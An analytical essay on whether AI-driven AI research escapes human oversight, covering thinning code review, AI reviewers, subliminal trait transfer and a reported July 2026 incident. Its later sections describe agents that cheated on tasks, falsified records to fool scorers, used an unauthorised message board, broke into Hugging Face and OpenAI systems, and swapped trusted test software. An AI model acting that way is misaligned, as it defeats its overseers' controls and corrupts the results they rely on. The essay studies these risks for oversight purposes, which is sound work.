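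That same month Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, claimed that AI was drastically accelerating AI development. This contradicts the other two documents only if "drastically" means at least twice as fast. If AI made progress one and a half times as fast, a year's worth would take eight months. An executive could fairly call that drastic, and the risk report would still be correct that the pace hadn't doubled. Still, Amodei's claim suggests a much bigger change than the risk report does, and neither includes a number that outsiders can check.

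According to CNA's headline on METR's October assessment, Anthropic's models are improving "nearly twice as fast" with help from AI. METR had already found that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. The pace may have increased between August and October, or Anthropic may have been too cautious in August. Either way, "nearly twice" is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it hadn't reached a doubling.

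Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that agents work reliably on their own only on short tasks. Anthropic could still have a large speed-up if that is true, because a researcher who closely directs several agents can get far more done even if none of them could finish a long project alone. But Naam's reading counts against the idea that AI research already proceeds without human direction.

The evidence is therefore consistent with a substantial gain in speed, perhaps a near doubling at Anthropic by October, with people still directing the research. It doesn't show that each gain is now large enough to make the next one come sooner.

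## Whether people can still understand and check the code

People can direct AI research only as well as they understand its results, and AI agents now write the code behind many of those results. Software companies rely on code review to check this code, but the practice was developed for code written by people.

### What a reviewer does

Code reviewers look for defects in a change, but they also learn how that part of the system works, and they become partly responsible for the change when they approve it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main challenge. They also cite a 2014 study of three open-source projects, in which participation in review predicted how many defects turned up after release.

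In the example of the filter that removed the pages about drug doses, the colleague who approved the twelve lines missed the fault, but she had read them. When the new model got doses wrong, she might have remembered a rule about digits and saved the company weeks of searching. If nobody had read the rule, the company would have had to start with thousands of changes that all looked equally harmless.

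A person who writes code normally understands it, and review adds a second person who does. But the reviewer of an agent's code may be the first person to read it, so a hasty approval can mean that nobody knows what the code does.

Reviewers are more likely to approve code hastily when there is more of it. A reviewer with two hours a day for 500 lines can spend about 14 seconds on each line. If the amount of code grows eightfold, as it has per engineer at Anthropic, and she still has two hours, she can either spend less than two seconds on each line or read one line in eight at the old pace and skip the rest.

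The reviewer in the example can also spend more time reading code if she no longer writes it. One Anthropic engineer estimated in 2025 that at least 70% of the job had shifted to reviewing and revising code. If the reviewer went from two hours of reading a day to six, each line would get three eighths of its former reading time. She would need 16 hours a day to read everything as carefully as before.

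She doesn't have to read everything equally carefully. A team can skim the fix for a broken export button and study every line of a program that scores a model's answers. This works well when somebody can tell in advance which changes matter, but a twelve-line rule about price lists doesn't look like it could affect medical advice.

### More code, fewer comments

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of less thorough code review in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The data for each quarter included between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

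The researchers grouped the pull requests by author. One group's code carried traces of AI use, such as a line that Claude Code adds to its commits, and they found no such traces in another group's code. They put 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter into a separate group, whether or not those accounts used AI. For each group, they measured how many merged pull requests another person had reviewed and how many comments people left on specific lines of the reviewed code.

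| Author of the pull request | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Outside the high-volume accounts, most changes still get a review, but reviewers leave far fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024, they left about one comment every 250 lines. By June 2026, they left about one every 690 lines when the author visibly used AI, and one every 550 lines otherwise.

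Most of this drop comes from the size of the changes. Judging from the monthly figures, the average reviewed pull request had about 370 lines in early 2024. By June 2026, the average was about 600 lines for those with no detected AI and 770 for those with detected AI. Comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter, from roughly 1.5 to 1.1. So reviewers seem to give each pull request somewhat less attention than before, though each one contains far more code.

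The high-volume accounts are a bigger worry. Their share of merged pull requests rose from about 5% to 15%, and by June 2026 four fifths of their pull requests were merged without review by anyone but the author. Part of the decline in review reflects a changing mix of projects, since the review rate in June was 44% in repositories active throughout the study. Some of these accounts may also submit routine updates that hardly need review, but Bodkin and colleagues didn't classify the changes by content.

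The comparison between AI-assisted and other code is weak because AI use can only partly be detected. By the second quarter of 2026, the team found signs of AI use in about 17% of pull requests, a figure it treats as a minimum. Some tools, including the command-line version of Codex, leave no mark by default, and a common way of merging commits erases the marks that other tools leave. The group with no detected AI use therefore contains an unknown amount of AI-written code. This may be why its comment rate has fallen almost as far as the AI-assisted group's, or reviewers may have less time for everyone's code.

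Measuring the overall decline doesn't require identifying which changes were AI-assisted. The decline also appears in the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, where the June rates were 36% and 52% of the early 2024 level. The evidence for a gap in review rates between AI-assisted and other changes is weaker. The gap averages about eight percentage points but disappears if projects are weighted by their number of contributors.

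It is also unclear how much the drop in comments reflects a loss of understanding. A reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say. The line counts include automatically generated files, which few people ever read. And the study excludes comments from AI reviewers, which may now catch the small mistakes that people used to point out.

Other studies of open-source projects give mixed evidence on how closely people review AI-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments on average than those from people, which it interprets as a sign of more active review. It also found that agents' pull requests were merged faster, possibly because they were narrower in scope. By contrast, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI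 were closed without an explicit review, and that contributors who didn't own the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a pull request can draw more comments in total but fewer per line, and some comments on an agent's work may be instructions to the agent. Neither study covers work inside a leading AI company, where the code and the incentives are different.

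### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's private records, which can show what happened to code review and to the code afterwards. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

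By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of developers reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had, on average, about twice as many to check.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People commented on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, and still approved about half without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

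These percentages don't reflect the growth in the total number of pull requests. For every 100 the company once handled, it now handles about 310. On that scale, the number that no person reviews has risen ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment has also risen, from about 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more than before, but not enough to keep up with the growth in code.

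He and colleagues found no sign that more code was being undone later, as one would expect if weaker review had let through a lot of bad code. The share of pull requests merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that reverted earlier changes declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

This is the best evidence that a company can review less of its code without obvious harm. It counts against the idea that people need to read every change, at least for ordinary business software over several months. He and his colleagues call it evidence against a sudden drop in quality and warn against concluding more from it. A high merge rate is weak evidence of quality once reviewers have become lenient, because lenient reviewers merge more. Neither measure covers incidents, undiscovered defects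 or code that has become hard to maintain.

They also found that as developers used more AI, the number of bug-fix pull requests rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, while the total number of pull requests rose to 1.8 times. The developers may have been fixing old bugs that nobody had had time for, as Claude did at Anthropic, or new ones that AI had introduced. The company's data don't distinguish between the two.

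The filter with the missing dosing pages would have looked fine by both measures, since the company merged it and nobody reverted it. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, proposes measuring how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be. Merge and revert rates don't capture this delay, but it can only be measured for problems that somebody eventually finds.

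### Whether people keep the skill to check

More reviewers and more hours won't help if the reviewers can no longer follow the code. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this can happen in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Bodkin and colleagues cite. She was writing mainly about operators of automated industrial plants. The machine handles the routine work, and the operator has to step in when something unusual goes wrong. Stepping in takes more skill than the routine work did, but the operator no longer gets the routine practice that kept those skills sharp.

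For engineers, the unusual event might be a failed training run that the agent can't diagnose. The engineer who has to take over may not have debugged anything by hand for months.

A randomised experiment offers some evidence about how people first acquire such skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers complete tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them and is used to write programs that handle several jobs at once. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant. Afterwards, all the developers took a quiz without AI on how the library worked, which included reading and debugging code.

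The developers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the unaided group's score, though news stories describe the AI group's score as 17% lower. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a later paper on AI and skill learning, reports a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations with a p-value of 0.010. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred experiments. The gap was largest in debugging, and the AI group was not significantly faster.

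Scores seem to have depended heavily on how developers used the assistant. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Developers without AI also ran into more errors, which apparently helped them understand the library, according to The Decoder. But the study randomized only access to AI and let developers choose how to use it, so those who handed over the coding may have been less skilled or less interested to begin with.

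The experiment is most relevant to new engineers, who may never learn enough to review code if they let agents write it from their first day. Its quiz covered an unfamiliar library, so it can't show whether experienced engineers lose what they already know. A company also doesn't need every engineer to understand every library, as long as somebody on the team understands each important part.

The most detailed account from inside an AI company comes from Anthropic (2025), which surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 Claude Code sessions. Some worried that by relying on Claude, people could lose the coding skills they need to supervise it, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". One engineer explained that debugging a hard problem by hand used to involve reading a lot of irrelevant code, and that this was how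 engineers learned the system. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns less about the system.

Engineers may need experience to spot Claude's mistakes when they look clever. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented junior engineer might have. Someone with less experience might have accepted it.

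Others at the company disagreed that this was a serious problem. Some said they learned faster with Claude because they could test more ideas. One admitted to losing skills but expected to regain them if needed. Another rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that programming will go back to how it was. That may be right about writing code, but it doesn't settle how much practice people need to check it. A few engineers were doing some tasks by hand to keep their skills.

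At that time most of the staff were still checking Claude's work closely. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, and many gave Claude mainly tasks whose results they could easily verify. But they were already stepping in less often. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human messages in a Claude Code session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to about 21. Easier work doesn't explain this change, because the tasks also became more complex over the same period.

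The staff's survey answers are less reliable than the session data, because the survey wasn't anonymous and Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. The study was also done before Claude wrote most of the company's merged code, so the share of work people hand over completely has probably risen since.

### What insiders say

More recent accounts come from individuals. They are testimony about how some people work, and several reach the public only through a chosen quotation.

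In his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, writes that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. The same passage, which Bodkin and colleagues quote, includes his remark about barely looking at raw code. He adds there that researchers and engineers increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". Selsam mainly argues that models are getting so good at recognising tests that people can no longer find out how the models would behave unobserved, and the loss of ownership is one part of that warning.

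Another OpenAI researcher, who posts on X as roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first one produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. Bodkin and colleagues quote the post, but because roon is a pseudonym, it is hard to know which team the post describes or how typical the practice is.

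Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, is much more enthusiastic. In July 2026 he posted a guide to the steps companies go through as they adopt AI, and he placed Anthropic at step 3, "pushing toward 4". According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary, at step 3 automatic reviews do much of the checking, and people look at a piece of work only when something flags it. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands of them run at once. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither step includes a check on whether anyone understands the result.

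Selsam wants the public to worry about AI, and Cherny wants companies to use more of it. Both describe people reading less of the code, and this is more credible because they have opposite reasons to exaggerate. But an engineer who skips the code might still understand a project well from its design, its tests and a few experiments.

The staff remarks in Anthropic's June 2026 post come from internal discussions. Anthropic chose them, published them with permission and says they reflect individual views as of May 2026. One employee describes days when everything breaks and they don't understand why, and other days when everything works well but they feel that nothing they do matters because everything is automated. Both experiences fit someone who has become a bystander, but one employee's feelings don't measure how well people understand the code.

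Anthropic reports that its staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year, even on the hardest tasks. The company treats this as evidence that Claude's code works. It probably is, in part, but interventions would also become less frequent if people had stopped looking closely enough to notice what needed correcting. Bodkin and colleagues point out that when someone does step in, the record doesn't show whether they understood the code or only saw that the output was wrong.

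### AI reviewers

If people can't read code as fast as agents write it, other AI systems can. Using AI to review code is the most practical way to handle the volume, and companies already do it. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired after many pull requests, and it can read every change in full, including small ones that a busy person would approve without reading closely.

Anthropic tested whether its automated reviewer, if run on every change, would have caught the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. The reviewer would have caught about a third of them before they reached production. All of these bugs had got past the checks that existed at the time, so the reviewer would have added to what people were already catching.

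It would also have left about two thirds of the bugs in place. If bugs per line and everything else stayed the same, a reviewer that stopped a third of these bugs would offset a 50% increase in code. After an eightfold increase, there would still be more than five times as many incidents as before (8 × 2/3 ≈ 5.3). Bugs per line may well have changed. Anthropic says that its staff don't fully agree, but that many of them thought Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. If that is right, the extra volume still outweighs what the reviewer catches, unless other checks have improved.

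The bugs in the test are also unusual because each had caused an incident that users or engineers noticed on a website. A faulty rule in a data filter causes no outage and triggers no alert. The test can't show whether an AI reviewer would be better or worse at finding such faults. Anthropic's post also doesn't give the number of false alarms. If a reviewer flags hundreds of harmless lines for every real bug, engineers may learn to ignore it.

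Anthropic presents the result as Claude catching mistakes that its engineers made and missed. But Claude now writes most of the code, so Claude as reviewer is mostly checking the work of the same model or a closely related one. The writing and reviewing models may share blind spots, as the agents and monitors in Anthropic's August alignment study could.

If a second copy of the agent that wrote the digit rule were given the same request and the same twelve lines, it would probably check whether the price lists were gone, find that the rule worked and approve it. It might catch a typing error or a crash, because those are visible in the code. But it would likely miss an assumption it shares with the author, in this case that a page full of digits is junk.

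A company can make the reviewer less like the model that wrote the code. It could use another developer's model, though the two models may have learned from much of the same text and so could share some assumptions. It could also give the reviewer different information, such as a random sample of the pages that the rule removed. Even an identical copy might spot the problem if it saw a few of the pharmacy pages. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in code written by people and in code written by Claude, then comparing the share of each that a Claude reviewer finds. A much lower rate on Claude's own code would show how far the one-third figure overstates the protection a company gets today.

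At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers covered most of the code that people no longer read, and revert rates didn't rise. This is some evidence that AI review works in practice. But the company introduced AI reviewers at the same time as it produced far more AI-written code, so the data can't show how much the reviewers helped keep revert rates from rising.

Reviewing code also teaches people how the system works, and they don't learn this when an AI reads the code for them, even if it is very good at finding defects. People could use the AI to help them learn. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, 42% of the staff used Claude every day to help them understand existing code, and an engineer who asks good questions may understand a change better than one who skims it unaided. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who asked about concepts did well on the quiz. Learning this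 way takes time, however, and saving time is the main reason to hand over the review.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone has shown that it is adequate. A sceptic could answer that nobody has shown human review to be adequate either, and that excellent engineers missed the bugs behind Anthropic's incidents. The sceptic has a point about finding defects, where the fair test is which combination of people and AI catches the most. But a company can't hold a model accountable for a bad approval, so an engineer is still responsible for the change. If she approved it because an AI reviewer did, and couldn't have judged it herself, she is in what the researcher Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control.

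## Whether faults can pass from one model to the next

When an engineer approves training code she couldn't judge, a mistake in it can affect every model the company later trains with it. Faults can reach later models in three main ways. The code or data may contain an ordinary bug, like the filter that removed the dosing pages. An agent may cheat on a test or an experiment, so that people keep the wrong model or training rewards the wrong behaviour. Or a misaligned system may change its successor on purpose. OpenAI has published evidence that bugs and cheating both affected the training of one of its models, but deliberate interference is much harder to document.

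### Broken tasks and rewarded cheating

Bugs in reinforcement learning tasks can do a different kind of damage from a faulty data filter, because they can reward the model for bad behaviour.

OpenAI describes several broken tasks in its technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In one, from 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access, unintentionally making the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to finish and eventually tried and failed to break into the service that supplied its software. In another, an agent had to give a post a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no setting for that. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward.

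A missing setting is a trivial bug that, in an ordinary product, an engineer would fix after somebody complained. Here it led to a model being rewarded for exceeding its permissions. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says its training runs are so large that it is hard to ensure every task has a legitimate solution.

Agents also cheated when the task made sense. One agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its version's outputs with those of a hidden original. It found a way to access the original and copied it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agent's written reasoning, which questions whether this is allowed and then concludes, "We just need solve. Fine." The copy scored well, so training reinforced the cheating.

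OpenAI later searched the models' written reasoning and found that this sort of cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. OpenAI thinks the faulty rewards may have made the attack more likely. That is plausible, but the increase in cheating doesn't prove it. A proper test would retrain the same model without those rewards and check whether it still attacks, but this would be very expensive.

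### The July attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The OpenAI model that did most of the damage there was an internal research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI was measuring how well the model could exploit security flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, and had left off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

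The agents found ways around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, running their own code on its servers and obtaining passwords and some private data.

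Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and a day later an investigation linked that activity to the break-in.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which deleted the board. Within about a day of the tests resuming, agents had found a new way to make one. OpenAI had trained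 these agents while the old board existed, so presumably the habit was in their weights and deleting files couldn't remove it.

The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. Of the 898 tasks, the 198 that no model had ever solved made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI emphasises that agents were looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already worked out the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis gave a similar account, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

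This account of the motive relies largely on the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI trusts less than it used to. METR's three investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Still, the agents wrote very openly about cheating in their reasoning, and in the cases METR saw, they falsified records to fool the scorer rather than people.

Many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. So a system can defeat its developers' restrictions because it is trying too hard to get a good score, even if it doesn't want power or freedom.

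The attempts to falsify records are a more direct threat to AI research than the break-in. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had made the record show results that their commands hadn't produced. METR saw only small trials of this, but more extensive fakery would also be harder to notice. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR finding false results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, although METR adds that the preparations for faking them remained visible. If agents successfully faked results in a research experiment, people could choose the next model's training method based on a result that never occurred.

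Agents also targeted OpenAI's own systems. On 9 July an agent replaced trusted test software in a shared store with its own version, in an attempt to make its task easier. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran the replacement. Ten days later, agents gained full control of a group of research machines. In September, OpenAI wrote that agents "had compromised our research infrastructure" and that it had temporarily shut down the container service used for training. The agents had therefore reached systems that future models depend on. METR's investigation didn't cover this activity, so it provides no outside check on what the agents were trying to do.

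Some of the agents involved on 19 July ran on a different internal model. They found access keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to get back in. Access to the same machines was enough for the second model to benefit from the first one's break-in, without the first one's weights or training.

### How one model can pick up another's traits

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack, along with any models derived from it. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family. A derived model starts from its parent's weights, so it is likely to start with its parent's faults too. Researchers have also found that a model can pick up traits from another model's output, even when the output appears unrelated to those traits.

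Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that one model can pass a trait to another through training data that never mentions the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and train a second model, the student, on the rest. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the teacher's, although the replies it was trained on never mention the animal.

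For a trait to pass from one model to another, the two normally have to share a starting point. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the work by Cloud's team, a love of owls passed between models built on the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Cloud's team offered a theoretical explanation. If teacher and student began with the same weights, adjusting the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves its weights partly in the direction the teacher's weights had moved. A student with different starting weights can learn the same numbers through unrelated changes.

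*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer between Qwen and another family, OLMo. After training on numbers from an OLMo model that favoured tigers, the Qwen student named tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4%. But a larger set of experiments suggests that teacher and student don't strictly need to share a starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students under different conditions. They counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student trained on numbers from an unbiased model, and measured how much the preference had increased in those students.

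| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every comparison student | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the same design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

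Most of the increases without a shared start were tiny, but the largest with neither in common was 61 points. Tang and colleagues also cite two teams that passed preferences between model families through filtered ordinary text, which can carry more hints that a filter misses.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method of further training that uses less computation because it leaves the original weights alone and learns a small set of additions to them. In one test, a student model that had picked up a preference for wolves named them 50% of the time when the opening instructions matched those used in training, but only 13% of the time with no instructions. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the weights, and they call it a fragile by-product of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect while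 adjusting all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

Dubiński and colleagues ran the same test with cheating instead of a harmless animal preference. They altered a teacher so that it tried to cheat in every game against a chess program it could not beat honestly, then had it produce 100,000 sequences of numbers. Students trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without the training. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered or randomly altered teacher tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

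Those students shared a base model with the teacher. They learned from the numbers it produced and from the probabilities it gave to its 32 most likely next word fragments. Developers commonly use these probabilities to train one model on another, so the set-up is realistic in that respect. But the researchers deliberately made the teacher an extreme cheater, and a real model with a slight tendency to cheat might pass on much less.

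A fault can also spread to other behaviour once a model has it. Nief and colleagues recount a 2025 finding by Betley and others that further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model misbehave in general. Others have since found the effect in several families and sizes of model. Dubiński and colleagues, citing 2025 work by MacDiarmid and others, worry about a subtler outcome, a "reward seeker" that behaves well in most ordinary use but cheats on tests that can be gamed. Developers who saw only its ordinary behaviour could easily choose it to help train the next model.

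Traits pass on in this way only when a model's output becomes training data. An agent's hidden preference can reach the next model if the company trains that model on the agent's solutions to programming problems, but it can't do so through a script that just loads files or restarts a failed machine, because the next model doesn't learn from the script's text. The share of a company's code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of this risk. To assess it, the company would need to know which of its training examples came from which model.

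### Deliberate interference

An agent could try to shape its successor by putting its own examples into the training data, changing the program that scores attempts, or falsifying the tests the company uses to decide which model to keep. It might not need unauthorized access to influence the next model. Piper describes researchers who expect the current generation of models to make key decisions about the next one, because those decisions will be too complex for people to follow without the models' help.

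The agents in July had some of the abilities needed to deliberately alter a successor, and for a while they had the necessary access. But the evidence doesn't show that they were interested in future models. To establish that a system had deliberately altered its successor, investigators would need to find a change to the training, evidence that the system intended the change to affect the later model, and a resulting difference in that model. The evidence from the attack on Hugging Face doesn't meet this standard. The agents' recorded reasoning is about passing their own tests, and the one altered piece of software that might have affected other work apparently never ran.

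Such a change could be very hard to find afterwards. The computer scientist Ken Thompson argued in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that reading a program's source code can't establish that the program is safe, because the tools that process the code may be corrupt. People therefore have to trust whoever made the tools. If the same agents maintain the training code, the tests and the programs that check both, engineers can't rule out a fault just because they find nothing wrong, since the tools they rely on may be corrupt too.

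A model trained on another model's output can pick up behaviour that isn't visible in the data. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name, then trained a student model on number sequences from that teacher. The student answered in French 23.5% of the time when a request contained one of those names, and never when it contained a man's name. The student's training data contained no names and no French. The researchers gave the teacher this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment shows that hidden behaviour can pass between models this way, but not that an AI system would choose to pass it on.

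Investigators also need to know where an observed fault came from. METR has proposed that they ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A company that kept training in the meantime might finish a successor model before it learned the cause. In July, METR and OpenAI agreed that the outside investigation would not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so the published explanation comes from OpenAI.

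### Why faults might fade instead

The fear that faults will compound assumes that each generation makes them worse faster than people can correct them. A simple model shows what this requires. If training multiplies the rate of some fault by *a*, and testing and repair then remove a share *c* of it, then

next model's fault rate = this model's fault rate × *a* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose a model cheats on 4% of tasks, and training each new model doubles the previous model's rate before any repair. If repair removes 60% of the cheating each time, the next model cheats on 3.2% of tasks and the one after on about 2.6%. If repair removes only 40%, the rate rises to 4.8% and then to about 5.8%.

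The evidence on *a* is mixed. In the chess experiment, the students cheated less than their teacher, so the habit would weaken as it passed from one model to another if nothing reinforced it. A model that starts from new random weights should inherit even less. But in OpenAI's training run, rewards made cheating more common. Faults that earn a reward are therefore the most likely to grow, and other faults will probably fade unless something keeps reintroducing them.

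As for *c*, developers do repair known faults. In Anthropic's August study, a Claude model corrected much of the misbehaviour in a slightly stronger model. OpenAI now trains its models with scoring programs that reward them for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for customers can make a model over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym tests. But those protections don't change the model's weights, so a new model built from those weights could still attack if somebody ran it without the same protections, as OpenAI did in July.

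Repair also works best on the faults that people can see. Suppose a model has 100 obvious faults and 10 hidden ones, and each round of repair removes 90% of the obvious faults but only 10% of the hidden ones. After two rounds, one obvious fault and about eight hidden ones remain. The model has far fewer faults than before, but the tests miss almost all of those that remain.

Better tools could uncover some of these faults. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify traits a student model has picked up by examining how its weights changed, without access to its training data. The method matches those changes to words, which suits a trait like a fondness for owls, but a tendency to cheat only when nobody seems to be checking may be harder to match to a word.

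## Whether control passes to fewer people

Someone at an AI company could deliberately give a model a hidden trait, though today they would probably need several colleagues to help or ignore it. Chan and colleagues warn that this obstacle could disappear if automation leaves "radically fewer human researchers". They cite two 2025 works that deal largely with governments and armies. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how AI could concentrate power, at the extreme in "a single country, a single company, or even just one person".

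MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a dictator needs supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that those supporters can desert. AI systems that always followed orders could do the same work without deserting. The leaders of an AI company also depend on people who can quit, and coding agents could reduce that dependence.

### What staff can refuse to do

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company wants its next model to secretly favour his other businesses when it advises customers. He can't easily do it alone. One engineer has to add the training examples, another has to run the training, and a third has to make sure the tests don't expose the change. He has to tell each of them part of the plan or deceive them. Any of them can argue, refuse, or tell the board, a regulator or a journalist. If he fires an engineer who refuses, he loses time, because the replacement has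 to learn the system and might refuse too.

The number of people involved makes a big difference. If each of *n* people has a 5% chance of blocking or exposing the plan, and they decide independently, then

chance that nobody does = 0.95^*n*

If each person decides independently, the plan has about a 13% chance of going through with 40 people and about an 86% chance with three. But real colleagues don't decide independently. A leader can pick the most loyal people, and staff who own shares in the company all have the same reason to keep quiet. In the worst case, 40 such people are hardly a better safeguard than three.

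Staff don't always use their power to restrain a leader, either. When OpenAI's board, the formal check on Sam Altman, dismissed him in November 2023, most of the company's employees threatened to leave, which helped to return him as chief executive within days. Staff can also misjudge a danger. A few weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company's on-call staff advised that a test didn't need to stop.

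Automation would probably weaken the staff's power gradually. At first, agents write the code and engineers approve it. The engineers can still refuse, but may not recognise what they are approving. Later, one engineer directs agents that do the work of a whole team, so fewer people hear about each change. In the end, leaders could instruct the agents directly without any other employee needing to know.

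People may also learn less about one another's work. An employee quoted by Anthropic described work as a "gift economy of small favors", such as getting a colleague's script to run, each of which created "a little mutual awareness". Claude now does many of these favours faster, but a person who helps with a script also learns what it is for and might ask an awkward question about it. OpenAI's researchers have likewise been taking fewer technical problems to their colleagues.

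Agents could refuse improper orders too, and developers already train models to refuse some harmful requests. But 40 copies of the same model are much more likely than 40 people to give the same answer. Whoever controls the training can also produce a version that refuses less often. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents that refused didn't stop the others.

In one respect, automation could make abuse easier to expose. A chief executive's spoken hint to an employee leaves no record, but an order to an AI agent normally exists as text. An independent auditor who could read such orders might find evidence that no auditor could find today. This works only if the leaders can't delete the logs or decide who sees them.

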